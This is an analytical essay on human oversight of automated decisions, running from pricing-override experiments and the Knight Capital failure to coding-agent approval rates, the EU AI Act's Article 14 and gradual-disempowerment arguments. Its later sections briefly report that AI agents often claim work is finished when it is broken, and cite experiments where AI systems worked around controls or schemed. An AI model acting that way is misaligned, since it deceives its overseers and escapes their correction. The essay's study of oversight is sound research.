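In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can gain by giving up authority, because a subordinate who can't be overruled works harder to find good projects. This incentive has no effect on software, but it may matter for the employees who work with it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm that gives the final decision either to an AI system or to an employee.

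In one model, an automated system finds the firm's best choice with a known probability and otherwise finds nothing. An employee has to work to learn anything, and has preferences that differ somewhat from the firm's. If the system decides, the employee's work matters only when the system finds nothing, so a better system gives the employee less reason to work. If the employee decides, the work matters more often, because the employee can replace the system's choice with one they prefer.

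Suppose the best price earns the firm $100 and an informed manager's preferred price earns $90. The manager gets a fifth as much personal benefit from the firm's best price as from her own, and without a system she would learn enough to set a good price 80% of the time. If the cost of her effort rises with its square, and the system succeeds with probability *E*, the chance that she is informed is

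0.8 × (1 − *E*) if the system decides, and 0.8 × (1 − 0.2*E*) if she does.

| Chance that the system finds the best price | System decides: manager informed | System decides: firm earns | Manager decides: manager informed | Manager decides: firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | – | 80% | $72 |
| 50% | 40% | $68 | 72% | $79 |
| 80% | 16% | $83 | 67% | $87 |
| 95% | 4% | $95 | 65% | $92 |

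If a system succeeds half the time and has the final say, the manager stops paying attention, and the firm does worse than with no system. The firm does better when the manager has the final say, unless the system is very reliable. Athey and colleagues also give a simplified condition under which the system should always decide when effort has this kind of cost. That condition doesn't follow from their payoff equations, which the table uses.

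In some cases the firm would choose a worse system than it could have. One version, which Athey and colleagues call "unreliable AI", fails more often than necessary so that employees stay alert. Another, "antagonistic AI", recommends things that employees dislike, so they work harder to avoid accepting them. The firm always prefers a better system if its employees' interests differ enough from its own, or if their effort hardly responds to the system's quality.

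Athey and colleagues derive these results from theory and don't test them on data. Their basic model leaves out the main danger of a changing market, which is that a real pricing system can give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the model, the system either finds the best choice or reports that it has found nothing, and everybody knows how often it succeeds. The model also has no bonuses for useful overrides, which might keep people informed at a lower cost than deliberately bad software would.

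A firm could also ask people for their own price before showing them the system's. At the aluminium company that Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer studied, salespeople entered a price, then saw the model's and could revise their own. The experiment compared seeing the model's price with not seeing it, so it didn't test whether the order mattered.

### Using the software without following it

Firms may have to offer an override before their staff will use a system. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* with 300 laboratory participants in Germany. Each participant played five games of many rounds, running one of two competing firms and setting a price between 0 and 5 in every round. Sixty computerised customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split equally if the prices matched, but none would pay more than 4.

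One group set its own prices. Participants in a second group could hand pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, but couldn't take control back until the game ended. In a third group, the algorithm only recommended prices, and participants could override it in any round.

The algorithm had learned to collude. It charged 4 as long as the competitor did. If the competitor undercut it, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. Participants had practised against the algorithm and knew that it aimed to maximise their long-run profit.

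| | No algorithm | Full delegation | Override allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share choosing the algorithm | – | 53% | 82% |
| Average market price, first game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, last game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

The right to override raised adoption by 29 percentage points, in line with Dietvorst's earlier experiments. But it also removed most of the algorithm's benefit to the firms. Each participant earned 120 points a round when both handed over pricing completely, but only about 69 when both chose the algorithm and could override it.

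A single override could do harm beyond the round in which it was made. For example, the algorithm might recommend a price of 1 to both firms after one undercuts the other. If both follow it, each earns 30 points and the next recommendation is 4. A participant who charges 4 straight away sells nothing, and the recommendation stays at 1 for another round. Each recommendation made sense as part of a sequence but looked like a mistake on its own. Participants told to charge 1 set a higher price 32% to 43% of the time, depending on the game.

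The lower prices hurt the firms but helped their customers, so the experiment isn't evidence that overriding was bad for the market. The algorithm's advantage also came from a strategy towards one competitor, and such a strategy depends on consistency more than most pricing does. But the experiment does show that adoption is a poor measure of success for a firm that wants its staff to use a system, because people may choose the system and then reject the recommendations that make it work.

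### Blocking the worst overrides

A firm that can predict which overrides are likely to lose money can block those and allow the rest. Suppose managers override 70 prices. Half of the overrides gain $40 each and half lose $50 each, so together they lose $350. Banning overrides would avoid that loss. A filter that stops 70% of the bad overrides and 20% of the good ones would turn it into a gain of $595.

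Zalando's experiments support this approach. Overrides that its software predicted would do well contributed to profit, while those it predicted would do badly did not. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of the research, recommends that companies use algorithms to predict the quality of overrides and block the inefficient ones. The experiments tested the predictions over a few weeks, but they did not test a filter that stayed in place as the market changed.

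A filter of this kind may fail when the firm most needs its managers. If it relies on the same outdated assumptions about demand as the pricing system, it will classify overrides that suit the new market as mistakes. Suppose 60 of the 70 overrides are now good, but the filter blocks 70% of the good ones and only 20% of the bad ones. It would then block 42 good overrides and 2 bad ones.

| | Gain from good overrides | Loss from bad overrides | Net result |
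|---|---|---|---|
| Normal market, no filter | $1,400 | $1,750 | −$350 |
| Normal market, filter | $1,120 | $525 | +$595 |
| Changed market, no filter | $2,400 | $500 | +$1,900 |
| Changed market, filter | $720 | $400 | +$320 |

The filter now costs the firm $1,580, but the overrides it allows still show a profit. Nobody sees what the blocked overrides would have earned, and blocking them will look right when judged by the software's predictions.

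The firm can guard against this by letting a random tenth of the blocked overrides take effect. In the normal market, that costs about $95 per 1,000 prices. In the changed market, it earns about $158 per 1,000, and the firm can discover that the filter is wrong by comparing these overrides with those it still blocks. It would have to compare profit, not forecast accuracy, because inaccurate forecasts can be profitable. At the US airline, for example, analysts inflate their forecasts to correct an old algorithm, so a filter that blocked inaccurate forecasts would lower revenue.

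### What the algorithm learns from an override

An override can also change the system's later prices. If an algorithm has charged $100 for months and sold 40 units a day, it has no data on sales at $120. If a manager sets the price to $120 for a few days and the firm sells 36 units a day, the algorithm then has data showing that the higher price brings in more revenue.

Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang found that people and an algorithm together can earn more than either alone, according to *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary from Cohen's consultancy, CRA. This happens only if the manager's judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to improve what the algorithm learns, but is not so biased that it cancels the algorithm's advantage. A manager who enters $101 instead of $100 gives the algorithm almost no new information, because random variation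 in sales will hide the effect of a $1 difference. One who always cuts the price to $60 does provide new information, but the firm may lose more on those sales than the information is worth.

The best use of overrides also changes over time, from improving what the algorithm learns to correcting its errors. This suggests that a firm should welcome some variety in its managers' prices when it introduces a system or enters a new market, and expect better reasons for an override once the system has plenty of data. CRA gives no figures for the gain, and the summary describes an analysis rather than results from a firm that adopted the rule.

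To learn correctly when managers override its prices, an algorithm needs a record of both the price it recommended and the price the customer saw. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) raises the question of whether the manager's decision or the algorithm's produced the result when a manager overrides the price of a holiday let. Suppose the software recommends a rate 10% above the usual one, the manager keeps the usual rate, and a guest books. If the software attributes that booking to its recommendation, it will learn that guests accept higher rates.

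Recording why the manager stepped in also helps. If she charges $120 only during trade fairs and sells 50 units a day, the algorithm may learn to associate higher prices with higher sales. If she records "trade fair" as the reason, the firm can separate the effect of the event from that of the price. But if people have to explain overrides and not acceptances, they may accept bad recommendations to avoid the work, as the US government alleged RealPage's clients did. Picking a reason from a short menu would take less effort than writing an essay or talking to an adviser. The argument for recording reasons is based on how algorithms learn, not on a trial of the practice.

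### Putting people's knowledge into the system

A firm can reduce the need for overrides by collecting what people know before the system sets a price. The airline analyst already supplies such knowledge by marking a school holiday. A merchant does too by entering a manufacturer's sales figures for a new part, and the tool can then use those figures in every store.

*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* tests a less direct method, which learns from a person's past decisions. The aluminium company's model copied how each salesperson usually weighed factors such as metal cost, order size and the client's identity. In an experiment covering more than 2,000 quotes over eight working days, salespeople saw the model's price on a random selection of quotes. Showing it raised gross profit by $9.53 for each product line in a quote, or as much as 10%. Salespeople often ignored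 the model's price, but they followed it more for regular clients and frequently bought products.

In the same research's simulations, letting the model set every price raised expected profit by 5.3% over the salespeople's own prices, and a hybrid that sometimes returned the decision to the salesperson raised it by 6.8%. The hybrid treated a gap between a salesperson's price and the price predicted by the model of her pricing as a sign that she might have information the model lacked. A filter like the one above could treat the same gap as a reason to block her. Whether an unusual price reflects knowledge or error differs from person to person, so the research estimated a separate rule for each salesperson. The field experiment tested the recommendations but not the hybrid.

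People can also supply limits instead of prices. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, give a theoretical framework in which an analyst uses their knowledge to set a guardrail for an algorithm's decisions. An airline could, for example, set a minimum fare during a border closure. This takes less work than reviewing every fare, but Zalando's limits may have ruled out some large price cuts that would have been profitable, so a guardrail needs a scheduled review.

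### Scores, audits and practice

Managers can't learn from their overrides without being told the results. But scoring overrides one at a time is unreliable because so much else affects sales. Suppose a manager makes 70 overrides a week and the firm blocks half of them at random. The overrides add an average of $10 each to profit, but profit per item normally varies with a standard deviation of $100. The firm would need about 45 weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, using a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With ten managers, it would need less than five weeks to judge a type of override that they all make, such as discounts on new products.

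The experiments at Zalando and the car-parts retailer show that firms can measure overrides in this way, but not that people improve once they see their scores. The closest evidence is from Zara, where managers of franchise stores followed more recommendations after the company added the previous year's result to their own revenue score. But that feedback covered a whole clearance sale, and following more recommendations doesn't show that the managers' judgement improved.

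Scoring overrides also misses every bad recommendation that people accepted. To find these, a firm needs random audits, in which someone checks a few prices that nobody questioned. In the earlier example, random checks cost slightly more than they saved in normal times, but gave early warning of a rising error rate. The auditor should work out a price before looking at the system's, or they may repeat the first reviewer's mistake. Audits help only if the auditor can recognise a bad price, which becomes harder as skills fade.

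Regular practice without the system could help with that. An analyst might forecast a few flights each month from the raw bookings, without seeing the software's forecast, and then compare the two. Using past flights would put no revenue at risk. Using current ones would cost more, but would also give the algorithm the independent decisions that Chen and Cohen's work suggests are useful for learning. The accounting firm that forgot how to calculate depreciation shows why practice might be worth paying for, but we can't tell much from its experience about how much practice would have preserved the skill.

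### A stop that somebody owns

All these measures depend on the firm having time to think. The SEC (the US securities regulator) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a company that did not have that time. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally stopped based on a count of completed trades, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

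On 1 August, customer orders activated it. The server kept generating new orders from part of a batch of 212, and within 45 minutes Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order.

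Knight had no procedure for halting the router. Its technicians searched for the cause while the system kept trading, and in one attempted fix they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old function then started on those servers too. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

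Staff can decide to disconnect a system before they know what is wrong with it. Suppose stopping a healthy system costs $1 million, and leaving a faulty one running for another minute costs $10 million. If the chance of a real fault is above about 9%, stopping at once is better than waiting a minute to find out more. Staff can't be expected to do this calculation during an emergency, so the firm has to choose the threshold beforehand. It also has to name the person on duty who may stop the system without asking anyone, an authority that the Zillow employees who noticed the overpayments didn't have.

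Some of this can be automatic. One of Knight's trading groups already had shutdowns for certain strategies, which took effect when losses passed a limit, but Knight hadn't applied the idea to the router. The previous October, a desk had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had mostly responded by changing the system involved so that the same thing couldn't happen again, and hadn't looked for wider weaknesses.

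Knight's loss is a strong argument for having a stop procedure, but it cannot show whether one would have worked, because nobody can rerun that morning under better rules. A firm that stops its pricing system also needs another way to set prices. A hotel can return to the last rates a person approved, but a large airline needs a simpler automatic method, such as fixed limits on each fare, and has to test it before an emergency.

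A stop control also needs a visible sign of trouble. In the earlier airline example, the spiral-down effect costs so little from one departure to the next that it would not trigger any sensible limit on daily losses. Someone at the airline would need permission to test for the effect by closing the discount fare on a few randomly chosen departures.

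## What does this say about keeping humans in the loop for advanced AI?

Knight Capital was free to decide whether anyone could halt its trading system, but European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, suppliers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include software used to sort job applications or assess loan applicants.

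The text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what suppliers must enable human overseers to do. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

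Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the dates to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Neither airline pricing nor ordinary programming is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 will not govern most of the systems discussed here.

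Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green reviewed 41 policies and compared what they expect of overseers with research on how people use automated advice. People struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and often override the wrong ones. Green also warned that an overseer can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and can take the blame that belongs to the agency that chose it. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

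Article 14 is most open to this criticism where it relies on overseers staying aware of their own bias, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't reliably prevent that bias. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". But the law also requires oversight measures to match a system's risks and autonomy, so a supplier that offers only a warning may not comply. It is harder for a firm to prove that an overseer would notice a fault in time than to prove that it has a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is about how to test such duties.

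### How often people refuse an agent

Most of the recent evidence about approval comes from programming. An *AI agent* is software built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps. A coding agent does this by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. Many coding agents ask for approval before a step that could do damage, so for those steps they work like the recommendation systems in hotels.

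*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. A model that classifies actions as safe or dangerous blocked 89% of the same commands.

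Anthropic used these results to help justify a change to its own product. The testers had nothing to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers or the automatic check refused harmless commands in the experiment. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had nothing to lose at the start either. It also fits Bainbridge's account of fading attention.

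Many users no longer approve every step. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point switched approvals off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off. In August 2026 the company made the automatic check the default on most individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

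Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. It also says that experienced users interrupt the agent slightly more often. They may be moving from approving steps in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong, but neither finding shows whether they stop the right actions.

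Independent evidence supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

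Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The sample is not representative, and developers reported their own habits.

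Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review. Approval requests often don't show people anything that concrete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that gaps in the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The sample includes only reported problems, so it can't show how often a user's review prevented one.

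### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and about 196,000 proposed changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

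The company reached its target only in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and linked an increase of about 46% to AI. The rest of the rise was shared across the company. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the 46% estimate is uncertain.

The total number of changes more than tripled, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The table converts He and colleagues' rounded percentages into numbers of changes, with the early 2025 total set at 100.

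| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes than before, so as a group they were not doing less work. But the number of changes that no human looked at grew ninefold. Automated reviewers filled part of the gap, and the share of changes they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

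The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little, like the small forecast adjustments at the British manufacturers. But developers undo a change only when somebody notices a fault and thinks the change is worth reversing, and fewer people were now looking for faults. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company placed no limit on what its developers spent on AI tools, so other firms may see smaller gains.

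Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counted reviewers' comments in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Part of this decline may reflect longer code rather than less careful reading, and some of the other changes probably involved undetected AI use.

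Automated review hasn't clearly reduced the pressure on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI to help with reviews had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. Teams with the largest backlogs may have adopted AI first, which would hide a benefit.

### What the person contributes

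Requiring human approval is worthwhile only if the person and the system together do better than the system alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the system alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to about the 41st on a bell curve.

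The combination tended to gain when people were better at the task than the AI system, and to lose when the system was better. It also did worse at choosing between options than at creating something new. These results resemble those at the car-parts retailer, where merchants improved on the tool only for new parts. The experiments predate today's agents, so their average is weak evidence about current systems. But if the pattern still holds, people will have less to add to the decisions that AI systems are good at as those systems improve.

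Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test with a 2026 system. The automatic check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Blocking every command that either the check or the testers refused would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the danger was visible in the commands themselves, so the testers had no private information to contribute. A developer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of a client's records might refuse a command that looks harmless to the automatic check.

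People may also lose the skill they would need to add anything to the AI's judgment. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced a tool that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

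The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting, but the study's design can't establish this. It compared two periods with different patients, and had no group of doctors who never used AI. In the second period, the detection rate was only 25.3% even with AI, lower than the rate without it three months earlier. Perhaps the later patients had fewer growths, or the clinics were busier. All nineteen doctors were experienced, so the results also don't show what happens to people who learn with AI from the beginning.

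Bodkin and colleagues cite better evidence about learning, from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who used AI ended up with a weaker grasp of the concepts and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, and on average they did not save significant time. Reviewers need those skills, so a company, like the accounting firm, could run short of capable overseers even if its present staff forget nothing.

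### How far the comparison with pricing holds

Some of what happened to pricing analysts is happening to developers. In both cases, software produces more decisions than people can check, and serious errors are rare enough that reviewers' attention fades. Firms also reorganise around the new volume. To return to its old workload per reviewer, the software company would need about twice as many reviewers as it had in April 2026, or it would have to give up much of its output. An airline with millions of fares would face the same choice.

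Competition probably discourages both. Suppose a rival has the same reviewers but requires a written comment on 39% of changes, as the company did in early 2025. With 65 commented reviews, it could complete about 167 changes, while the company completes 310. The rival's code might be better, but customers and investors would see the slower output first.

The results of a pricing decision appear sooner than those of an agent's work. A shop knows within days whether a new price sold more shirts, whereas a flaw in a program may go unnoticed for years. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws in AI research can get into a trained model, and that removing them is expensive because the developer has to retrain the model. The difference is one of degree, since quick, measurable results can also mislead, as they did at the airline with the spiral-down effect.

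A single mistake by an agent can also do far more damage, which makes even a careless check more valuable. Suppose one command in 1,000 would cause $50,000 of damage, and reading each request costs $1 of a developer's time. A developer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands prevents $6.80 of damage per request on average. That is more than the check costs, so a half-attentive person is still worth having unless something else does the same job better. For a $50 pricing error, at the same rates, the check would save less than a cent.

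Coding agents also differ from airline pricing systems in that they describe their own work. An airline's optimiser produces a number with no explanation, while a coding agent writes the program, often the tests as well, and then a summary of what it has done. The information a reviewer relies on can therefore be wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often got output that was plausible but wrong.

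An advanced AI system might itself take account of who is checking its work and how. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems worked around controls or schemed against their instructions. No optimiser in the pricing studies behaved this way, so they can't show how well people would oversee such a system. The nearest case is the hotel algorithm, whose supplier had a reason to exaggerate its recommendations, but that motive belonged to a company, and managers could learn to discount the advice. The pricing studies do show that people often miss errors even when nothing is trying to hide them.

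However, a person can ask an AI system to explain a change, look for faults in it or identify the parts that need a closer look. Hotel managers and airline analysts had little such help. Anthropic's automatic check is the clearest example of the value of this help, but such a check may miss the same faults as the agent it examines, especially if the same company built both. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until somebody has shown that the review is adequate.

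The two kinds of system are also starting to merge. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had participants use an on-screen dashboard to design pricing rules, which then competed for 50 rounds without any changes. Most of the features added to the dashboard, such as warnings about price wars, led participants to choose rules that produced higher prices. Language models that reason through a problem before answering designed rules that charged substantially more than those designed by people. Prices could be controlled only by choosing the rules, and the dashboard's designer could influence that choice without setting a price.

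### Ask people about the things they know

Supporters of human approval can fairly object that most of the discouraging results come from asking people whether a command is dangerous, which is often a technical question that a machine can learn to answer. The better question is whether the command matches what the user wanted, because only the user knows that.

The survey by Wu and colleagues supports this distinction. Developers mostly interrupted an agent because it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. This may also be why Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, since a plan shows how the agent has interpreted their request. In the pricing studies, too, people did best when they had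 information that the software lacked.

On this view, an agent can reduce thoughtless approval by asking users less often and telling them more each time. It would ask once about its plan, then again before changing anything critical or departing from what the user had agreed to. Each request would state the effect, such as "this deletes 4,000 customer records", instead of only the command. Developers say they want something similar, since 65% would like the agent to check with them before it changes critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when their instructions are ambiguous.

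Making people answerable for the result may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A second reviewer, as in the EU's rule on biometric identification, adds some protection too. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch about 25%, still far less than the automatic check catches. The real figure would probably be lower, because two tired colleagues will often miss the same commands.

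Another argument for keeping humans in the loop is that someone should be responsible for the decision, however many errors they catch. A 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, says that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Its supporters might want a person to make that decision even if software made fewer mistakes, because a person can answer to others for it. Bodkin and colleagues add that approval means nothing if the person doesn't understand what they are approving.

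The amount of work makes supervision difficult. In the survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. If a team uses the time it saves to produce more code, it will soon have more plans to approve. Better questions would slow the growth of the reviewers' work, but wouldn't stop it unless somebody limited the output.

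### Limits, audits and the power to stop

The alternative is for people to decide in advance what a system may do, check samples of its work and have the authority to halt it, rather than approve ordinary actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, provides a starting point. It argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that a more capable agent doesn't have to be more autonomous.

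The earlier figures show why this might be a better use of people's time. If an automatic check has already stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and a person catches only about 5% of the rest, reading a request costs $1 and saves about 28 cents on average. Now suppose the firm asks for approval only for a class of action, such as changing a live database, in which one in 20 would do $50,000 of damage if nothing stopped it. With the same automatic check and the same 5% catch rate, reading a request saves about $14 on average. The person would probably also read more carefully if there were fewer requests.

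Claude Code's automatic mode already combines limits with occasional human decisions. Anthropic designed it never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside destination. If its check blocks three actions in a row, the agent goes back to asking the user. Many developers seem to want such controls. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more freedom, in more than half of the responses developers wanted agents whose actions are limited, easy to observe or reversible.

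A firm can limit individual actions without knowing whether its staff still understand what they are building. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, study it, and then question the people responsible at short notice, much like an oral examination. They would answer without AI help, and at least one of them would have to explain each important part. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the problem was fixed.

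The auditor could examine a random sample of projects. If the staff responsible fail to understand a quarter of the company's projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits, which is a lot of expert time. The power to hold up a release also matters, because without it, noticing a problem achieved little at Zillow.

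No AI company has tried these audits. Few people have the necessary expertise, and an auditor who depends on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Some current measures of oversight also don't include whether the overseer understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. Here "leads" means that a person supervises the work and approves the result, but doesn't have to understand it.

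Sampling also requires records, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. An audit may come too late to prevent an irreversible mistake, so a firm would need to rule out the worst actions beforehand and revise its limits as conditions changed. This approach leaves people fewer decisions, but each one matters more, and they still need to have kept enough skill to make them.

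### If control weakens anyway

Some researchers doubt that organisations will keep meaningful control under either approach. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work.

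Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café chain serves what people like because people have wages to spend, and they have wages because employers need them. If AI does most of the work, people will have less wage income to spend, and businesses will have less reason to serve them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to listen to them. Companies that profit from the change could use their money to influence politics and culture, making it harder to resist.

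Kulveit and colleagues expect oversight to be one of the places where the process begins. They argue that AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise closely, and that firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose to those that don't. They expect firms and individuals to then invest less in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back. People could end up well off but with little influence, or unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

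The software company's experience fits the early steps of this argument. The company set a target for output, and within ten months nearly a third of its changes had no human reviewer, without anyone having to decide that human review was unimportant. *Level Up!* quotes a firm that has gone further and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

Pricing supports the argument less well. Competition has not quickly eliminated inefficient firms. A large US airline used much the same algorithm for 25 years, and small hotels kept managers in charge of prices even where the software alone would probably have done better. Airlines can't do without their systems, but owners, regulators and passengers still have power over the airlines. Depending on software for one task falls far short of losing influence over an economy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people keep this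 power because they still own, staff and buy from the airlines, and that earlier software replaced only narrow tasks.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios more generally for treating technology as the driving force and society as passive. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it, such as protest, new laws or workers who refuse to cooperate. People react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so a widely believed warning could change the outcome. The RealPage settlement, which bars the company from discouraging refusals, is a small example of such a response.

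This criticism is stronger against the claim that people would let the process continue than against the claim that the pressures exist. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the process and organise to stop it. They argue that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce each other, so a response in one area may fail because of changes in the others. Jedlička identifies ways society could push back but doesn't estimate how strong they are. His alternative isn't reassuring either, since he expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

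Article 14 provides evidence for both sides. European lawmakers saw a risk and required human oversight before most of the systems covered were in wide use. Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of response. But the lawmakers then postponed the requirement by more than a year, while companies continued to change how their staff work with AI.
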